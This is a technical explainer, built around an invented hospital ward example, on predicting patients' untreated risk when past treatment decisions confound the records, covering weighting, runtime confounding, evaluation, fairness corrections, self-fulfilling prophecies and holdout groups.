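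All three estimators get their information about the untreated outcome only from untreated patients, which makes them less precise. In the ward, the weighted estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 2.6 percentage points. It would have been 1.4 points if staff had treated none of the 1,000 patients. The records contain 500 untreated patients but are only as informative as 286 patients from a ward without treatment, because 100 untreated frail patients have to represent half of the ward. If staff had treated 98% of the frail patients, only ten would have remained untreated, each would count as fifty, and the standard error would be almost 8 points.

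This tends to affect weighting most. Boyer and colleagues used a US heart study to estimate how accurate two models would be if nobody took statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs). The standard errors from weighting were 60% to 160% larger than those from regression.

### When the finished model can't use frailty

A developer may need an input to correct the training data but be unable to give it to the finished model, a problem Coston and colleagues call runtime confounding. For example, staff might record frailty only after the model has made its prediction. The law may also bar an input such as race that influenced past decisions, or an institution may want a simpler model. In Coston and colleagues' child-welfare application, the software couldn't analyse hotline calls in real time.

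Developers commonly respond by dropping the input from training as well, which brings back the 28%. The size of the error depends on how the mix of untreated patients differs from the mix of all patients:

$$60\%\times(0.2-0.5)+20\%\times(0.8-0.5)=-12\%.$$

Guessing frailty from the remaining inputs doesn't help, because the guess contains no information that those inputs lacked.

Coston and colleagues instead use two stages. The developer first fits a model to the untreated patients, using all the inputs, including frailty, and uses it to predict the untreated risk of every patient in the records, treated or not. The developer then fits a second model to reproduce those predictions from only the permitted inputs. In the ward, the first model predicts 60% and 20%, and the second averages them over the actual mix of patients to give 40%. Holding the blood culture order at "not ordered" failed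 because it skipped this averaging. The doubly robust version replaces the first model's predictions with the corrected values from the formula above.

In one simulation, the finished model could use 400 of 500 inputs. The mean squared error was 16.6 for the ordinary regression on cases with the relevant treatment, 12.3 for the two-stage method and 11.1 for the doubly robust version. The ordinary regression did best in another simulation, where the unavailable inputs had little influence and the researchers used random forests, a flexible method that made large estimation errors there. The correction therefore helps only if the bias it removes is larger than the estimation error it adds.

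The more recent *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) also gives a range for the individual outcome. It constructs prediction intervals for this setting, including cases where the model is used on a different population. Its guarantees still depend on causal assumptions that the paper describes as untestable.

### Treatment that starts after the prediction

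The ward's staff decide about treatment once, but a patient can start a preventive drug at any time over many years. QRISK3, a UK model, predicts the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and doctors can use such predictions to decide who should take statins. Its developers excluded people who were already taking statins. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* that some of the others may have started during the ten years, which researchers call treatment drop-in. A patient's predicted risk might therefore be below 10% only because similar patients soon received statins.

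Training only on people who never started statins doesn't solve the problem. Doctors tend to prescribe statins when a patient's cholesterol or blood pressure gets worse, so those who go ten years without them are the ones who stayed relatively healthy. Ending each record when a patient starts statins has a similar flaw, because it assumes the decision to start depended only on what the doctor knew at the beginning. Developers can't add later cholesterol readings as inputs either, because those readings don't exist yet at the time of the prediction. Statins also lower cholesterol, so adjusting for later readings hides part of the drug's benefit.

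Sperrin and colleagues use a marginal structural model, which extends inverse probability weighting to a series of decisions. Let $A_k$ be the treatment in year $k$ and $X_k$ the patient's features that year. Each patient gets the weight

$$w=\prod_k\frac{P(A_k\mid \text{earlier treatment},X_0)}{P(A_k\mid \text{earlier treatment},X_0,\ldots,X_k)}.$$

The denominator is the chance of the decision the doctor made, given everything on record by that year. The numerator is the same chance given only the starting features and earlier treatment, and it keeps the weights from becoming needlessly large. Suppose a patient had an 80% chance of staying untreated in each of two years, judging by her starting features. Her cholesterol then rose, which reduced her chance of staying untreated in the second year to 40%, but her doctor still didn't prescribe statins. Her weight is $(0.8\times0.8)/(0.8\times0.4)=2$,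 so she also represents a similar patient who did start statins. The developer fits the weighted model with the starting features and the treatment history as inputs, and then predicts with treatment set to "none" in every year.

In a simulation with half of the patients on treatment at each of two times, Sperrin and colleagues compared the share of patients whose untreated risk each model predicted to be above 40%. The share was 29.2% with the marginal structural model, 14.9% with a model fitted to people untreated at the start, and 2.9% with a model that ignored treatment. This was a favourable test because the simulated data satisfied the assumption of no unrecorded common causes.

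They also applied the method to the primary care records of almost 3 million people in England. At a 10% threshold for ten-year risk, 26.2% of people qualified for statins under the marginal structural model, compared with 22.6% under a model that ignored later statin use. This difference is probably too large to come from statins alone, because fewer than 6% of the people started them and the model estimated that they lowered the odds of cardiovascular disease by only about 10%. Much of the difference may come from the marginal structural model's correction for people who left the database early, which the simpler model lacked.

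### Borrowing the treatment effect from trials

The estimate of 10% calls for caution because published trials put the reduction in risk from statins at about 25%. The drug may look weaker here because doctors prescribed it to patients whose risk was higher for reasons missing from the records, and because some patients stop taking it.

Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, use the 25% reduction in risk found in trials as the effect of statins, rather than estimating it from the records. The model multiplies a person's rate of disease by 0.75 from the day they start statins. It estimates everything else from the data and predicts each person's risk if they never start.

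A similar method works in the ward even if nobody records frailty. Suppose a trial has shown that treatment prevents three quarters of deteriorations. The 65 events among treated patients would then have been $65/0.25=260$ without treatment. Adding the 140 events among the untreated gives 400, the correct total. However, the method needs an accurate estimate of the treatment effect from the trial. If that estimate had been a reduction of one half, the total would be $130+140=270$, and the estimated risk of 27% would be below the treatment threshold.

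Xu and colleagues studied 1,678,727 people in England, of whom about 14% started statins during the study. Accounting for statins raised the average predicted risk at age 65 from 17.3% to 18.5% for men and from 9.9% to 10.4% for women. Across all ages, the share above the 10% threshold rose from 55.6% to 57.1% among men and from 33.5% to 34.8% among women. The correction was largest between the ages of 60 and 70, but many people of that age were already above the threshold, so it changed few decisions. The true correction may be smaller, because the model assumes that everybody with a prescription gets the full benefit.

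In an *Invited Commentary* (2021), Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia call the approach pragmatic and promising. It replaces an assumption about why doctors prescribed statins with an assumption that the trial result applies to these patients. Researchers can at least examine the second assumption by comparing results across trials.

Developers sometimes take a shortcut and apply the treatment effect from a trial to an ordinary model's prediction. *Making predictions under interventions*, a case study from New Zealand, notes that this assumes the ordinary prediction is the untreated risk. In the ward, cutting the ordinary model's prediction of 20.5% by three quarters gives a treated risk of about 5%, half the true 10%.

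### Never treated, or just not treated today

When treatment can start later, "the risk without treatment" has several possible meanings. Van Geloven and colleagues use the records of 2,045 Dutch dialysis patients, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant, to show how much these risks can differ. Their simple model, built for illustration, gives these ten-year figures for a 50-year-old who starts haemodialysis.

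| What the model predicts | Probability |
|---|---|
| Death if nobody received transplants | 59–62% |
| Death with transplants as usual | 43% |
| Death before receiving a transplant | 34% |
| Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% |

Only the figure for a world without transplants is independent of transplant policy. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that using any other figure to decide on a transplant could change the policy and make the prediction wrong. The other figures are useful for other purposes. The 34%, for instance, can help a patient who wants to know whether she is likely to survive the wait.

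Four estimation methods gave the range of 59% to 62%, but their agreement isn't strong evidence that the number is right. Two of the methods assume that only age and the type of dialysis influenced who got a transplant, and the other two add only body mass index, blood calcium and a measure of other illnesses. If surgeons preferred patients who were healthier in ways these measures don't capture, the patients left on dialysis were unusually ill, and the estimate is too high.

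Many developers don't say which risk they are predicting. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict death on dialysis. For five of them, the developers ended each record at transplantation without explaining how this affected the prediction's meaning. For another five, they didn't mention how they had handled transplants.

Sperrin and colleagues distinguish the risk if a doctor never treats a patient from the risk if she doesn't treat now but may later. The second can be falsely reassuring, because later treatment may be the only reason it is low. They therefore recommend using the never-treated risk to decide whether to start treatment. But a doctor who will see the patient again next year can wait and start a statin then if cholesterol is still high. That is a more realistic alternative to starting today than ten years without a statin. Developers can also predict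 the risk under such a rule if they state the rule fully and the records contain enough patients whose treatment happened to follow it.

The same data requirement limits long forecasts. If 10% of untreated patients start treatment every year, only 35% are still untreated after ten years, and they may include nobody from the highest-risk groups. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest shortening the forecast when this happens.

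A clinician may also want the risk with treatment. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, consider forecasting a patient's risk both if they never start treatment and if they start now and continue. The difference between the two risks is the benefit of treatment, but it can't replace them. A drug that lowers one patient's risk from 90% to 80% and another's from 15% to 5% has the same benefit for both, but a doctor might advise them differently about a dangerous procedure.

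A patient's forecasts should also be consistent from one visit to the next. Blood pressure predicts heart disease, and lowering it is how blood pressure drugs prevent the disease, so a model can count a drug's benefit twice, once through the prescription and again through the lower reading. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found that a model with a simple adjustment for treatment gave inconsistent risks over time. A model that explicitly accounted for both roles of blood pressure removed the inconsistency and was no worse at ranking patients.

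### Shifting the odds of treatment

Some questions don't involve treating everybody or nobody. A hospital might want to know what would happen if treatment became harder to get. Kim (2025), in *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift*, predicts outcomes under incremental interventions, which multiply each patient's odds of treatment by a chosen number $\delta$. If $\pi(X)$ is the current propensity to treat, the new one is

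$$q(X)=\frac{\delta\,\pi(X)}{\delta\,\pi(X)+1-\pi(X)}.$$

With $\delta=0.5$, the ward's staff would treat 67% of the frail instead of 80%, and 11% of the robust instead of 20%. The deterioration rate would be 30% among the frail, about 18% among the robust, and 24% overall. A developer can also choose a treatment rate first, such as 30% of all patients, and solve for the $\delta$ that produces it.

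This method doesn't need strict overlap. If staff treat every patient of some kind, then $\pi=1$ and $q=1$ for any positive $\delta$, so the calculation doesn't require estimating what would happen to such patients without treatment. The weights are also smaller. With $\delta=0.5$, an untreated frail patient counts as $1/(0.5\times0.8+0.2)\approx1.7$ patients instead of five, and no weight can exceed 2. The method still assumes consistency and no unrecorded common causes.

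In a simulated example where about 75% of people received treatment, Kim reduced the odds of treatment to a tenth and then a hundredth of their original value. Predictions from an ordinary regression no longer matched the resulting outcomes. Predictions from the adjusted regression did, but Kim had given that regression the correct form of model.

The requirements are weaker, but the target still depends on current practice. A forecast of 24% helps the ward's bed planner prepare for a treatment shortage, but it doesn't give a clinician her patient's untreated risk. The target can also change when the model is retrained. If the hospital refits the model after the shortage arrives and keeps $\delta=0.5$, the model will halve treatment odds that have already halved. To avoid this, the hospital would have to keep the old propensities or define its target as a fixed treatment rate for each kind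 of patient.

### Forecasts that the records seem to contradict

A correct forecast of the untreated risk will usually look too high next to the recorded outcomes, as the ward's first model did. Boyer and colleagues show how this can mislead a developer choosing between models. In their simulation, about half of the people received a treatment that lowered the outcome. Against the recorded outcomes, an ordinary regression had a mean squared error of 2.9, and a regression weighted to predict the untreated outcome had an error of 5.5. Against the outcomes that would have occurred without treatment, the ordinary regression's error was 3.6 and the weighted regression's was 1.0.

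When a model's predictions exceed the observed rate, hospitals often recalibrate it by scaling the predictions down to match. In the ward, that would lower the 40% prediction back to the observed 20.5%, or to 10% once staff treated everyone. Staff would then stop treating, and the oscillation would start again.

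## Testing predictions of outcomes that were not observed

Recorded outcomes make a correct forecast of the untreated risk look too high, so the hospital needs another way to test such forecasts. Testing the model only on untreated patients fails for the same reason that training on them did. In the ward's records from before any model, too few of the untreated patients were frail, and only 28% of the untreated deteriorated. On this test, a model that ignores frailty and predicts 28% for everyone gets a perfect result, while a model that correctly predicts 40% for the ward as a whole seems to overestimate.

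The test can also mislead when the model does use frailty. Suppose the model correctly predicts a 60% risk for frail patients and a 20% risk for robust ones, and flags everyone above 30%, so it flags all the frail patients. Developers often judge flags by their precision (the share of flagged patients who deteriorate), their true-positive rate (the share of deteriorating patients the model flags) and their false-positive rate (the share of non-deteriorating patients it flags). For the 1,000 patients in the ward's records, the results depend heavily on whose outcomes the hospital counts.

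| Measure | All recorded outcomes | Untreated patients only | If staff treated nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 24% | 60% | 60% |
| True-positive rate | 59% | 43% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 48% | 11% | 33% |

Only the last column matters for a forecast of untreated risk. Testing on untreated patients gives the correct precision, because untreated frail patients are typical of all frail patients. It gives incorrect values for the other two measures, because they depend on the mix of frail and robust patients.

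### Measuring performance against the untreated outcome

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) defines counterfactual versions of these measures by replacing the recorded outcome $Y$ with the untreated outcome $Y^0$. For example, the counterfactual true-positive rate is the chance that the model flags a patient who would deteriorate without treatment. If a model is calibrated in this sense, about 60% of patients with a predicted risk of about 60% would deteriorate without treatment.

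Nobody can count these patients directly, because $Y^0$ was never recorded for the treated ones. Coston and colleagues replace $Y^0$ with the doubly robust value from the previous section, written here as $\phi_i$ for patient $i$, which combines the estimated untreated risk $\hat m$ with a correction based on the propensities.

If $F_i$ is 1 for flagged patients and 0 for the rest, the estimates are

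$$\text{precision}=\frac{\sum_i F_i\phi_i}{\sum_i F_i},\qquad \text{true-positive rate}=\frac{\sum_i F_i\phi_i}{\sum_i\phi_i}.$$

The false-positive rate has the same form as the true-positive rate, with $1-\phi_i$ in place of $\phi_i$. To check calibration, one averages $\phi_i$ over the patients whose predictions fall within a narrow range and compares the average with the predictions.

In the earlier example where $\hat m$ gave everyone a 28% risk but the propensities were correct, the values add up to 300 for the frail patients and 100 for the robust patients, so the estimated true-positive rate is $300/400=75\%$, which is correct. Only the totals are meaningful, because an individual value can fall outside the range of a probability. For example, an untreated frail patient who deteriorates gets a value of $0.28+0.72/0.2=3.88$, which can't be a risk because it is above 1.

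A weakness of this method is that $\hat m$ can be the model under test, as it was when Coston and colleagues tested their own counterfactual model. If the propensities are right, they correct the errors in $\hat m$. But if both $\hat m$ and the propensities leave out frailty, the average of $\phi_i$ is 28%, and a model that predicts 28% passes the test.

Coston and colleagues first tried the method on 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew the outcome both with and without treatment. The cases fell into two groups, each with an average 40% risk of a bad outcome without treatment. Treatment cut each case's risk by 90%. It was more likely for high-risk cases and for members of one group, 71% of whom received it, compared with 40% of the other group. Overall, 17% of cases had a recorded bad outcome.

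The researchers compared an ordinary logistic regression on all recorded outcomes with one fitted only to untreated cases. The ordinary model looked better when tested against the recorded outcomes but was worse against the true untreated outcomes. The doubly robust estimates came closest to showing this correctly. Adding the treatment decision to the ordinary model's inputs didn't fix the problem. This was an easy test for the method, because the regressions for treatment and untreated risk had the right form and the simulation contained no unrecorded common causes.

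### The child-welfare hotline

Coston and colleagues used real data from a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate each report. The data covered over 30,000 calls, each with more than 1,000 features taken from the call and from county records on everyone involved. They treated not investigating as the baseline action and predicted whether someone would refer the case to the hotline again within six months. Earlier work had predicted whether the county would remove the child from home, but removal happens only after an investigation, so it can't be used to measure the risk without one.

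The ordinary model was a random forest trained on all the calls, and the counterfactual model was a random forest trained only on the calls that workers hadn't investigated. When tested on all recorded outcomes, the ordinary model ranked cases better and was well calibrated, while the counterfactual model seemed to overestimate risk. On calls without an investigation, the two did about equally well. In the doubly robust test, the counterfactual model ranked cases better and was well calibrated, while the ordinary model underestimated risk.

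Nobody knows the true untreated outcomes here, so the researchers looked for other evidence on which test to trust. After an investigation, social workers decide whether to offer the family services and whether to place the child outside the home. If they judge risk competently, the children they place should have the highest predicted risk, and the cases nobody investigated should have the lowest. The counterfactual model's predictions followed this order. The ordinary model rated more cases as high-risk among the uninvestigated calls than in any other group.

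| Later decision | AUROC of ordinary model | AUROC of counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|
| Placement outside the home | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Services for the family | 0.40 | 0.63 |

If each model selected half of the calls for investigation, about the current share, the ordinary model would miss nearly half of the cases that ended in placement, while the counterfactual model would miss 27%.

These checks are strong evidence against the ordinary model, which did worse than chance at identifying the families that social workers worried about most. They are weaker evidence for the counterfactual model, because the same agency decides on placement and services. A model could therefore do well by learning what concerns social workers, whether or not it endangers children. Coston and colleagues also assume that the recorded features capture whatever influenced both the decision to investigate and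 the risk of another referral. They argue that this is reasonable because the features include most of what call workers see, but they acknowledge that nobody can test it.

### Fairness corrections that backfire

Standard fairness measures also compare predictions with recorded outcomes. Coston and colleagues imagine a model that perfectly predicts which students will fail an exam without a tutor. Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. The model's predictions are all correct, but it will appear to have more false positives among boys because some of the boys it flagged passed with a tutor's help.

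Similarly, the hotline's counterfactual model looked badly calibrated by race when it was tested on recorded outcomes. Workers were more likely to investigate calls about Black families, and the investigations reduced the risk of another referral. The model was well calibrated for both Black and white families in the doubly robust test.

Correcting the apparent unfairness can make a model actually unfair. Coston and colleagues showed this with the simulated data (the hotline data were already balanced on the standard measures). They applied a common correction that adjusts a model's scores until both groups have equal error rates on recorded outcomes. In the table, the miss rate is the average of 1 minus the score among people with a bad outcome, and the false-alarm rate is the average score among everyone else.

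| Group | Recorded miss rate | Recorded false-alarm rate | Untreated miss rate | Untreated false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often treated, before correction | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Seldom treated, before correction | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Often treated, after correction | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Seldom treated, after correction | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

The correction removed a gap of 0.02 between the groups' recorded miss rates but created a gap of 0.06 between their untreated miss rates. The model now underestimated risk more for the group that already got less treatment. A different correction, which reweights the training data until both groups have the same recorded rate of bad outcomes, also made equal untreated rates unequal.

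Coston and colleagues prove that equality on the recorded measure carries over to the counterfactual one only if a balance condition holds. For the rate of bad outcomes, it is enough that people with the same untreated outcome are equally likely to get treatment whatever their group, and that the groups get treatment equally often and fare equally well with it. The researchers consider this unlikely in child welfare or criminal justice.

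### Treatment over time and models of the wrong form

Keogh and van Geloven adapt the test to treatments that can start at any point after a prediction. To check predictions for patients who never get treatment, they end each record in the test data when treatment starts. They weight the patients who remain by the inverse of their estimated chance of having stayed untreated so far. The developer has to estimate these chances from the test data, because doctors there may prescribe differently from those in the training data.

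Keogh and van Geloven applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver transplant between 2014 and 2019. The models predicted the risk of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The weighted outcomes were within 2% of the predictions for no transplant and within 6% for a transplant. They also calculated a c-index, which resembles the AUROC but accounts for when events happen. It was 0.749 without a transplant and 0.561 with one, so the models were fairly good at identifying who was in most danger without a transplant, but only slightly better than chance at identifying who would do worst after one.

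The test needs enough people who follow the treatment plan for long enough. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* describes a case where the data did not support this condition or the assumption that there were no unrecorded common causes. The researchers mainly tested their predictions by assuming that their estimated treatment effects were correct, which is circular, and they concede that this is still difficult to avoid.

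Boyer and colleagues show that weighting the prediction errors of untreated people gives a valid measure of how well any model predicts untreated outcomes, even if the model fits badly or wasn't built to predict them. In their simulation, the outcome depended on the square of a feature, and they deliberately left the square out of both models. On recorded outcomes, the ordinary model appeared better, with a mean squared error of 16.8 against 19.5 for a model weighted for the untreated outcome. The weighted test gave 17.5 and 15.0, which matched the true errors and showed that the second model was better at predicting untreated outcomes.

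Their results for statins were less clear. They used data from 4,149 eligible participants in a US heart study. On recorded outcomes, the ordinary model's error was 0.069 and the statin-free model's was 0.072. The doubly robust test reversed the order, with 0.090 for the ordinary model and 0.087 for the statin-free model. That gap is smaller than the standard error of either figure, although both figures come from the same patients, so some of the chance error cancels out. Weighting alone gave 0.109 for the ordinary model and 0.099 for the statin-free model. The two methods should agree if their models of treatment and outcome are correct, so Boyer and colleagues suspect that at least one of those models is wrong.

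### How much could an unrecorded cause matter?

All of these tests assume that the records contain every common cause of treatment and outcome. Sensitivity analysis replaces that assumption with a limit on how much an unrecorded cause could matter, and calculates the range of results that limit allows.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, place the limit on the difference in risk between people who received the action of interest and similar people who didn't. In the ward's terms, let $\delta(X)$ be the untreated risk of treated patients minus that of untreated patients with the same features. Then

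$$P(Y^0=1\mid X)=P(Y=1\mid X,A=0)+P(A=1\mid X)\,\delta(X).$$

The hospital can estimate everything on the right except $\delta$. If nobody records frailty, the untreated risk is $28\%+0.5\,\delta$. The hospital doesn't know that the true $\delta$ is 24 percentage points, which gives 40%. Suppose the staff are sure that the patients they treat are between 0 and 30 points more at risk than those they leave untreated. The untreated risk then lies between 28% and 43%.

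This range contains the 30% treatment threshold, so we can't tell from it whether to treat. The original figure is fragile, since a $\delta$ of only 4 points is enough to reach the threshold. Rambachan and colleagues calculate a similar "breakdown" level for a credit score at a large Australian bank. The score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes if one ignored unrecorded causes. The breakdown level is the amount of unrecorded influence at which that difference would disappear, and people who know the bank can judge whether that amount is plausible. The choice of limit also substantially changed which applicants were predicted to be low or high risk.

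The range is only as credible as the assumed limit on the influence of unrecorded causes. A lender can base this limit on a related outcome that it observes for everyone, such as default on other loans. If cases are assigned to officials at random, differences between strict and lenient officials can also help set the limit. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) proposes setting it as a multiple of the influence of the recorded causes. For example, an analyst could assume that the unrecorded causes matter no more than all the recorded ones combined. *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (2023) finds that the range should be narrower when the recorded features predict the outcome more accurately.

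A range is harder to use than a score. Staff can't rank two patients whose ranges overlap, and they need a rule for ranges that cross the threshold. A cautious hospital might use the upper end, which is 43% in the ward, and so treat everyone. It would then have no new outcomes from untreated patients to help narrow the range.

### Accurate models that harm patients

Even if a hospital knows exactly how accurate its model is, it can't tell from this whether the model helps patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. The hospital used to treat all of them, but now it uses a model to predict survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only those with slow-growing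 tumours, who live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefit most.

As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. With radiotherapy, 70 of the patients with slow tumours and 50 of those with fast tumours survive for six months. Without it, only 20 of those with fast tumours do. Under the new rule, 30 more patients die within six months, but the model becomes better at separating survivors from non-survivors because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

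The reverse can happen in the ward. Suppose nobody gets treatment at first, and staff then use the model to treat only the frail patients, whose risk falls from 60% to 15%. The robust patients' risk stays at 20%, so the patients with the highest predicted risk now do slightly better than the rest.

| New rule | Result before | Result after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy only for slow tumours | 120 of 200 survive | 90 of 200 survive | 0.60 | 0.75 |
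| Ward treatment only for frail patients | 400 of 1,000 deteriorate | 175 of 1,000 deteriorate | 0.71 | 0.46 |

A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would keep the harmful rule and might abandon the beneficial one.

The formal results of van Amsterdam and colleagues apply to a simple case. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody, the new rule treats only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment therefore changes. When treatment helps both groups, the AUROC can't fall if the rule treats the group with the better outlook, and it always falls if the rule treats the group at higher risk. Both results hold whether the hospital used to treat everybody, so that the rule does harm, or nobody, so that the rule does good. Interpreting a change in the AUROC therefore requires knowing what the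 hospital did before. In the paper's numerical experiments, harmful rules could raise the AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

Calibration on recorded outcomes can also mislead. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated on recorded outcomes both before and after deployment only if it made no difference, either because staff treat everyone as they did before or because the treatment doesn't affect the patients for whom they changed it. This result doesn't apply to counterfactual calibration. The ward's 60% and 20% remain correct as untreated risks however many patients staff treat.

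The old policy in most hospitals is more complicated than treating everybody or nobody, and a falling AUROC can also mean that a model works badly on new patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster-randomised trial rather than routinely inferring harm or benefit from the AUROC. In such a trial, researchers randomly choose which caregivers get access to the model, then compare the outcomes of the two groups' patients.

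Suppose ten wards like the invented one get the model and ten don't. In the wards without it, staff go on treating 80% of the frail and 20% of the robust, and 20.5% of patients deteriorate. In the wards with it, staff treat as many patients as before, but they treat all the frail and none of the robust, and 17.5% deteriorate. If the model also ran in the other wards with its predictions hidden from staff, its AUROC on recorded outcomes would be 0.55 there and 0.46 in the wards that use it, even though fewer patients deteriorate in the wards that use it.

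The three-point difference depends on things that no accuracy measure covers, such as whether staff look at the prediction, believe it, and use it to treat patients they would otherwise have missed. If staff ignored a perfect forecast, the trial would find no benefit. Because the trial assigns the model at random, the comparison doesn't need a complete record of why staff treated each patient. But it measures the combined effect of the model and the staff's response, so a hospital can't assume the same benefit after retraining the model or changing the treatment threshold.

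## Withholding the prediction or the action at random

A trial that randomly denies some wards access to a model produces records that the model has not influenced. A hospital can keep such a group, called a holdout group, after the trial ends and train each new version of the model on its records. The hospital can withhold either the prediction or the treatment from the group, and the two choices measure different risks.

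The table covers the version of the ward in which staff without a model treat 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the robust ones. It gives the share of patients who would deteriorate in each kind of group.

| What the hospital withholds | Frail | Robust | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction | 24% | 17% | 20.5% |
| The treatment | 60% | 20% | 40% |

A hospital can measure the untreated risk only by withholding treatment. If it hides the prediction instead, it measures the risk under ordinary care, which includes whatever treatment staff give on their own initiative. If the hospital trained its next model on the patients whose predictions were hidden and kept the rule of treating above 30%, staff would treat nobody, because even the frail patients have a risk of only 24%. Staff can use a model trained this way to identify who needs something beyond ordinary care, but not who would be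 safe without ordinary care.

Hiding the prediction can still help estimate the untreated risk. Staff who see a prediction of 40% for everyone treat everyone, but without it they leave some patients of each kind untreated. If the records include frailty, inverse probability weighting then recovers the 40%. With the prediction hidden for 1,000 patients, the estimate is, as before, about as precise as one from 286 patients whom the hospital randomly leaves untreated. Compared with treating everyone, hiding the prediction for 1,000 patients leads to about 105 extra deteriorations, and withholding treatment from 286 leads to about 86. Hiding the prediction also works only if frailty explains the staff's choices, but it still lets a clinician decide about every patient.

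### How updating introduces bias

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) trace what happens when developers retrain a model on records from after its deployment. One of their examples is a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions partly from a patient's current drugs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of patients on a certain drug need emergency admission within a year, against 10% of similar patients who don't take it. The first model learns this from records that predate it. In January, doctors see its predictions and stop the drug for 80% of the patients who take it. Over the year, 14% of the patients who were taking it in January need admission, because a fifth of them still have a 30% risk and the rest now have a 10% risk.

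In December, the developers fit a new model to the drugs recorded in January and the admissions that followed. The model learns to associate the drug with a 14% risk, because most of the patients recorded as taking it in January soon stopped.

The new model correctly estimates the risk for a patient who takes the drug in January and whose doctor then sees the old model's warning. But once the hospital replaces the old model, doctors no longer see that warning. They see 14% instead and leave more patients on the drug, so admissions rise.

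With further retraining, the predictions can settle or keep alternating, as they did under the ward's two gradual policies. Liley and colleagues prove that exactly one prediction stays the same after retraining. They also prove that predictions starting anywhere else never settle on that value if, near it, raising a prediction by one point lowers the next one by one point or more.

Retraining can also make a better method look worse. In a simulation, Liley and colleagues first used a crude model that gave only two different predictions and had an average error of 0.124. They then switched to a logistic regression, which would have had an error of 0.056 if nobody had acted on the crude model. Because people did act on it, the regression's error was 0.197 when measured against the risks after those interventions and 0.215 when measured against the original risks. A hospital that compared the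 two models' errors might go back to the crude one.

One remedy is to record patients' features again after doctors have acted, so that the list of drugs matches the treatment that led to the outcome. Another is to specify exactly what doctors must do at each level of risk, so that developers can account for it. Where neither is practical, Liley and colleagues recommend a holdout group for whom nobody calculates a score. With no score to prompt a change, the January records still describe the treatment these patients go on to receive, and a model fitted to them again links the drug to a 30% risk. If the hospital chooses the group at random, it can also compare outcomes between the groups to see whether the score helps. (A hospital that calculates the score but hides it can check predictions against outcomes they didn't influence, which is also the idea behind proposals for AI "oracles" that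 erase some answers unread.)

### How many people to hold out

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out the best size for a group that goes without the score. Let $N$ be the number of people whom the hospital will either hold out or score with the updated model, and $n$ the number it holds out. If $k_1$ is the average cost for a person without a score, and $k_2(n)$ the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on $n$ people, the total is

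$$\ell(n)=k_1n+k_2(n)(N-n).$$

A larger holdout group improves the model but leaves more people without its score. If each addition of training data helps less than the last, and a well-trained score is better than none, then a single group size minimizes the total harm.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. An existing score helps doctors decide who should take aspirin, and it will need updating as the population changes. For a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, the best holdout size by one estimation method was 10,271 of 400,000 pregnancies, or about 2.6%. Another method gave 13,313, but the expected number of cases was almost the same, at 8,164 instead of 8,172. An error of a few thousand therefore matters little, and they advise erring towards a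 larger holdout group because harm can rise steeply when the group is too small.

Their figures imply roughly 15 to 30 extra cases in the holdout group over five years, while the score prevents 600 to 1,200 cases among everyone else. Both ranges are probably too high. The printed formula multiplies a woman's risk by 0.37 if she takes aspirin, but according to the trial evidence they cite, the factor should be about 0.63. This should affect the best holdout size much less than the case counts, because it exaggerates aspirin's benefit both with and without the score. The researchers also lacked the original patient data and had to simulate how the score improves with more training data.

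The best share of the population to hold out shrinks as the population grows. If the model's squared error is inversely proportional to the amount of training data, a population four times as large needs a holdout group only twice as large. A holdout group is therefore easier to justify in a national programme than in a single hospital.

Estimating the ward's untreated risk involves a harsher trade-off, because the hospital withholds a treatment that prevents three quarters of deteriorations. If the true risk is $p$ and $n$ patients go untreated, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and each untreated patient adds 0.3 expected deteriorations.

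| Patients left untreated | Standard error | Extra deteriorations |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.8 points | 7.5 |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 30 |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 120 |
| 1,600 | 1.2 points | 480 |

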